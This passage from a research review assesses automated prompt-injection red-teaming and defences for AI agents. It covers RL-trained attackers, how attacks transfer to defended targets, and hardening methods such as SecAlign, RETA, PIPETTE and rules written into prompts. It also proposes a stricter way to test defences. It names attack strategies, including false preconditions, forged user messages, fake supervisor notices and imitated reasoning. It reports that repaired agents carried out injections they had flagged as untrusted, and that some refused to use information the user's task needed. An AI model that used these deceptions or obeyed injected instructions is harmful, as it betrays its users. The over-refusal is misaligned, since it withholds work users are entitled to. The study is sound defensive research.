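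Changing how much the target reasons made little difference to the success of an attacker that had finished training. The Terra attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 48.4% of cases when Terra used low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium, the setting used in training, and 43.6% at high. Reasoning effort may matter more while an attacker is still learning. In *Heads of Security*, the gated GPT-OSS-20B was much easier to beat when it reasoned less during both training and testing, though it may also have been a weaker target at that setting.

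### Transfer from strong targets to weak ones

*Heads of Security* shows how much the direction of transfer matters. The table gives the success of its attackers, all trained with RL-Hammer, against three versions of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 new goals.

| Attacker trained against | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 99% | 82% | 1% |
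| Llama-3.3-70B with attention gates | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker that beat the SecAlign version also beat the undefended model, but an attacker trained on the undefended model almost never beat the SecAlign version. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern less strongly. Someone who tested only the attacker trained on the undefended model would have concluded that SecAlign removes nearly all of the weakness.

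The 72% in the third row is not good evidence that the gated and undefended models share a weakness. The attacker in that row never succeeded against the gated model in training, so it probably transferred a way of beating undefended Llama models that it had learned from its easy second target.

The attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Luna has a similar problem, because its easy target during training was undefended GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason little. Its 87% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B is therefore weak evidence that its attacks work on new models. Its 76% against Llama is better evidence, but the attacker is itself a Llama model and may write in a style that other Llama models readily follow.

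The same attacker succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign but never against Llama with the same defence, so knowing a model's defence isn't enough to reliably predict which attacks it will stop. The three attackers trained on versions of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna between 1% and 6% of the time, while the attacker trained on Luna succeeded 36% of the time. An attacker therefore had to train on Luna to learn most of what works against it.

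### Shared and particular weaknesses

The more models a strategy works on, the less its success reveals about any one of them. In information theory, an observation with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. If a strategy beats nine agents in ten, its success on Terra carries about 0.15 bits. If it beats only one in ten, its success on Terra carries about 3.3 bits.

A widely shared weakness may come from something most models have in common, such as training to follow instructions wherever they appear. It could also come from the benchmark. For example, if AgentDyn's tasks often contain genuine instructions in tool output, an agent that ignored all such instructions would fail the tasks, so every capable agent would be exposed in the same way.

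To find weaknesses particular to Terra, a researcher would compare each strategy's success rate across models. Suppose false preconditions work 45% of the time on Terra and 40% on average on other models, while forged user messages work 30% of the time on Terra and 5% on other models. False preconditions would be the greater danger to Terra's users, but the weakness to forged messages would be more specific to Terra. The published transfer results can't be used for this comparison because they give only one success rate for each pair of attacker and target.

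For repair, a weakness that many models share may be more useful to discover than one specific to the target, because a fix that works on one model might help the others, though this has to be tested separately.

### When more attacks don't help

The usual way to harden a model against prompt injection is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. In a pilot experiment for RETA, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks plus new ones from an RL-Hammer attacker. The new attacks clustered around two well-known templates. The trained model was better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

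On the benchmark's 420 cases, that is an increase from about 108 successes to 129. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The result is therefore weak evidence that the added attacks made the model more vulnerable to this family, and better evidence that they failed to protect it.

The average across all five unseen families is more favourable, having fallen from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those families are built on the templates that the RL-Hammer attacks clustered on, so the model had in effect trained on attacks similar to part of the test. This could account for much of the fall. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed without any attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

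A later experiment, described in Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, compared two real collections of attacks. Researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, retrained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and then tested both versions on three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
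|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the tool broke | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Success of the worst unseen attack | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this to both tools rewording the same few tricks, so that thousands of extra attacks added little that was new. By their measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training.

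But the test is small. If the two versions were equally robust and their results independent, a gap of eight or more tasks out of 40 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Reliably detecting a real gap of 20 percentage points would take about 90 tasks for each version. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks could succeed on them against the unprotected model, so 47.5% is not an estimate of how often the retrained model would fail in ordinary use.

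The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups that the researchers tried. This is some evidence, but if each set-up were a coin toss, at least three of the four would favour RL-Hammer about 31% of the time. The two collections also differ in more than size and variety, since the tools tend to produce attacks with different lengths and phrasing. A cleaner experiment would draw two training sets of equal size from one collection, one with many strategies and the other with few. If the varied set gave better protection, differences in wording or quantity would be unlikely to explain it.

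### Repairs that use more varied attacks

The second study also tested PIPETTE, a system that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. This fixes a flaw in RETA, whose attacker could earn its novelty reward without succeeding. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request.

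According to Zorz, ready-made attacks succeeded on average less than 0.5% of the time against two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. If the test had 97 tasks, as in RETA, the difference is three tasks, which shows only that the repair did no visible harm.

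RETA's own results are similar. In tests by He and colleagues on 40 vulnerable cases, the finished defence cut the average success of six kinds of adaptive attack, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B. The strongest of the six, a genetic search that keeps and varies the best attacks, succeeded in three cases, or 7.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The two studies shouldn't count as fully independent support for each other, since both come from the same three universities and start from the same small model.

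It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from knowing the attacker's strategies, because both systems also teach the agent to check its actions. RETA's intermediate versions give some idea of what each part contributes.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Five unseen families | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating safe examples, after the pilot's attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% |
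| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the varied attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and a reward for the user's task (RETA) | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Moving from fixed attacks to varied ones clearly helped. But in the first two rows, adding the reasoning also cut the success of unseen attack families by more than three quarters, even though that reasoning never mentions a strategy. The agent only has to spot any attempt to redirect it and justify its next action from the user's request. A repair like this can work even if no one understands why the old attacks succeeded.

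The evidence for the novelty reward is also weaker than it first appears. He and colleagues trained a new defence on the attacks from each of five periods and tested it on an unseen family of attacks. With the reward, the unseen family's success rate fell from 50% against the first defence to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends differ greatly, but the success rates against the final defences differ by only five percentage points.

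The repaired models still made mistakes. Some correctly described an injected task as untrusted but carried it out anyway, so their stated reasoning didn't control what they did. Others refused to use any information from a web page or file, including details they needed for the user's task. These refusals would count as successes if the repair were judged only by the attack success rate.

### GPT-5.6 after training with GPT-Red

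OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 are more encouraging and come from a far larger effort. Wallace and colleagues trained it on attacks from GPT-Red but held some material back:

- They sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- In each domain, such as web search, they kept one collection of tasks out of training.
- They left out the entire domain of coding agents.

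During training, the model's resistance rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to attacks and tasks it had not practised on, though it still failed often on some of the tests.

In a repeat of the human red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the original competition worked on GPT-5.6 (the automatic grader counted one success, but a human reviewer overruled it). Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's reasoning rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9%. GPT-Red produced this family of attacks, so the gain mainly shows that OpenAI repaired a known weakness. The tests on human attacks and on coding agents are better evidence of protection against new attacks.

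Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models doesn't show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.6's training differed in many other ways. OpenAI had also used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so the models from 5.2 to 5.5 had already been trained on such attacks. GPT-5.1 had not, but it is the oldest model and differs most from GPT-5.6 in other ways. To isolate GPT-Red's effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether their training includes GPT-Red's attacks.

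In a controlled comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the target. The target became most robust, and improved fastest, against the third. This is good evidence that trained attackers provide better training material. It isn't evidence that reading the attacks helps, because the method did not require anyone to interpret the attackers' strategies.

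GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so the score below 4% comes from an attacker that could test drafts on GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. In *Climbing the Hill*, attackers that did train against models of that generation, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, did much better. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the reasoning settings and probably the models differ. But if Luna and Terra received similar hardening, a newly trained attacker with only four billion parameters still found weaknesses that the hardening had missed.

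### Rules written from attack records

In most of these repairs, the target learns directly from the attacks. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) instead turned records of successful attacks into written rules, which they added to the target's prompt. Of these repairs, this comes closest to using what an attacker reveals about a model to fix it.

The attacker and target play simple economic games. In one, they divide 100 points, and each must cover a cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. A player who refuses every offer earns zero. The attacker is a language model whose weights stay fixed. A search program rewrites the attacker's prompt, runs several games with each version and keeps the version that earns the attacker the most profit.

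Before the search, the attacker earned 20 to 22 points on average, roughly half the available profit. Afterwards, it earned between 39 and 65, depending on which of six models it faced. Any deal that gives the attacker more than 40 leaves the target worse off than if it had refused. The attacker's methods included false explanations of how profit is calculated, false technical limits, and messages disguised as notices from a test supervisor.

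Wang and colleagues tried to harden a target model by selecting the games in which it had lost points, asking it to summarise its recurring mistakes, and putting the notes at the start of its prompt. They then ran the same attacker against it again.

| Target | Average profit before the rules | Average profit after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
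| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

Every target improved and ended above zero, so the rules helped against this attacker, but they didn't restore an even split, which would have given each player 20 points.

The result doesn't show that the notes identified the right weaknesses. The target could have avoided every losing deal by correctly applying one general rule, to refuse any deal worth less than zero, and writing that rule requires no attack records. A useful comparison would give one copy of the target that rule and another copy the notes from the attack records. If the notes worked better, especially against new kinds of deception, the records must have contributed something.

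Wang and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the hardened targets withstand a new search in most settings, though a minority need further rounds. They give no figures for this, so the main result applies only to an attacker that couldn't respond to the repair.

### The strongest test

A fixed attacker is too weak a test of a repair because the repair only has to stop what that attacker already does. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences on fixed collections of known attacks. For example, Wen and colleagues cite attack success rates of at most 2% against Meta-SecAlign on several agent benchmarks, but an attacker trained against it in *Heads of Security* reached 82%.

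A test of all three claims would combine steps that most studies take separately:

1. Write down the weakness, its supposed cause and the conditions under which it should appear, before any further testing.
2. Predict which new attacks will succeed, and on which other models, including cases where a rival explanation predicts something different.
3. Run those attacks and compare the results with the predictions.
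4. Harden one copy of the target against the supposed cause. Harden a second copy with the same number of attacks from an unrelated family, to measure the effect of general caution.
5. Test both copies on attacks that neither has seen and on ordinary tasks.
6. Train new attackers against the hardened target, with several seeds and starting points, and read what they do.

For the bicycle page, the researcher might harden the target only against preconditions written in ordinary prose. If accepting preconditions is the real cause, software notices that contain a precondition should also stop working as attacks, while other attacks should be less affected. The ordinary tasks should include some genuine preconditions, such as a form that requires a date before the agent can submit it. If the target refuses those too, the hardening has made it safer but less useful.

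The new attackers' strategies are as informative as their success rates. If the attackers return to false preconditions in different words, the repair probably taught the target to recognise particular phrases. If they switch to forged messages from the user, the repair may have worked, and the target has another weakness. Training the target on the old attacker's attacks can't protect it against strategies that attacker never used. Damianakis and Psounis found that the *Climbing the Hill* attacker didn't use fictional framing or switch languages, so a target hardened only on its attacks might remain weak to both.

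If the new attackers fail, the target may be robust, or the attackers may have had too few successes to learn from, as probably happened with the gated models in *Heads of Security*. So it is worth starting some attackers from one that already works elsewhere, as Yin and colleagues did with Muse-Spark. It also takes about 430 cases for each version of the target to reliably distinguish a 5% success rate from 10%, far more than the 40 used for RETA and PIPETTE.

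The table shows how much of this test each study carried out.

| Study | Account of the weakness | Repair | Attacker after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, *Climbing the Hill* | Strategies described from one task | None | None, though they tested an updated Muse-Spark |
| Ye and colleagues, on role confusion | A cause, with a measure that predicts success | None | None |
| *Heads of Security* | Attention lets untrusted text act as an instruction | Attention gates | Newly trained for each version |
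| He and colleagues, RETA | Named skills | Varied attacks and reasoning | Six adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
| PIPETTE, as described by Zorz | Attacks sorted by technique | Varied attacks and a check on each action | Adaptive attacks, 40 tasks |
| Wallace and colleagues | Families named by reading | Training on GPT-Red's attacks | GPT-Red, not trained on GPT-5.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Profit is the Red Team* | Written rules | Rules in the prompt | The same attacker; a new search without figures |

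None of these studies seems to have followed a written prediction with a targeted repair and then tested the repair against a newly trained attacker. The Go research came closest. People tested the ring strategy by hand on other programs, and each repair was later tested against a new attacker, which won every time.

Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning would be a good case for trying the full test on language models, because they already have a proposed cause, role confusion. If that explanation is right, a target that learns to tell its own reasoning from imitations by where the text comes from should also resist injections written in a user's voice, even if it has not trained on them. If it learns only to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, those injections should work as well as before.
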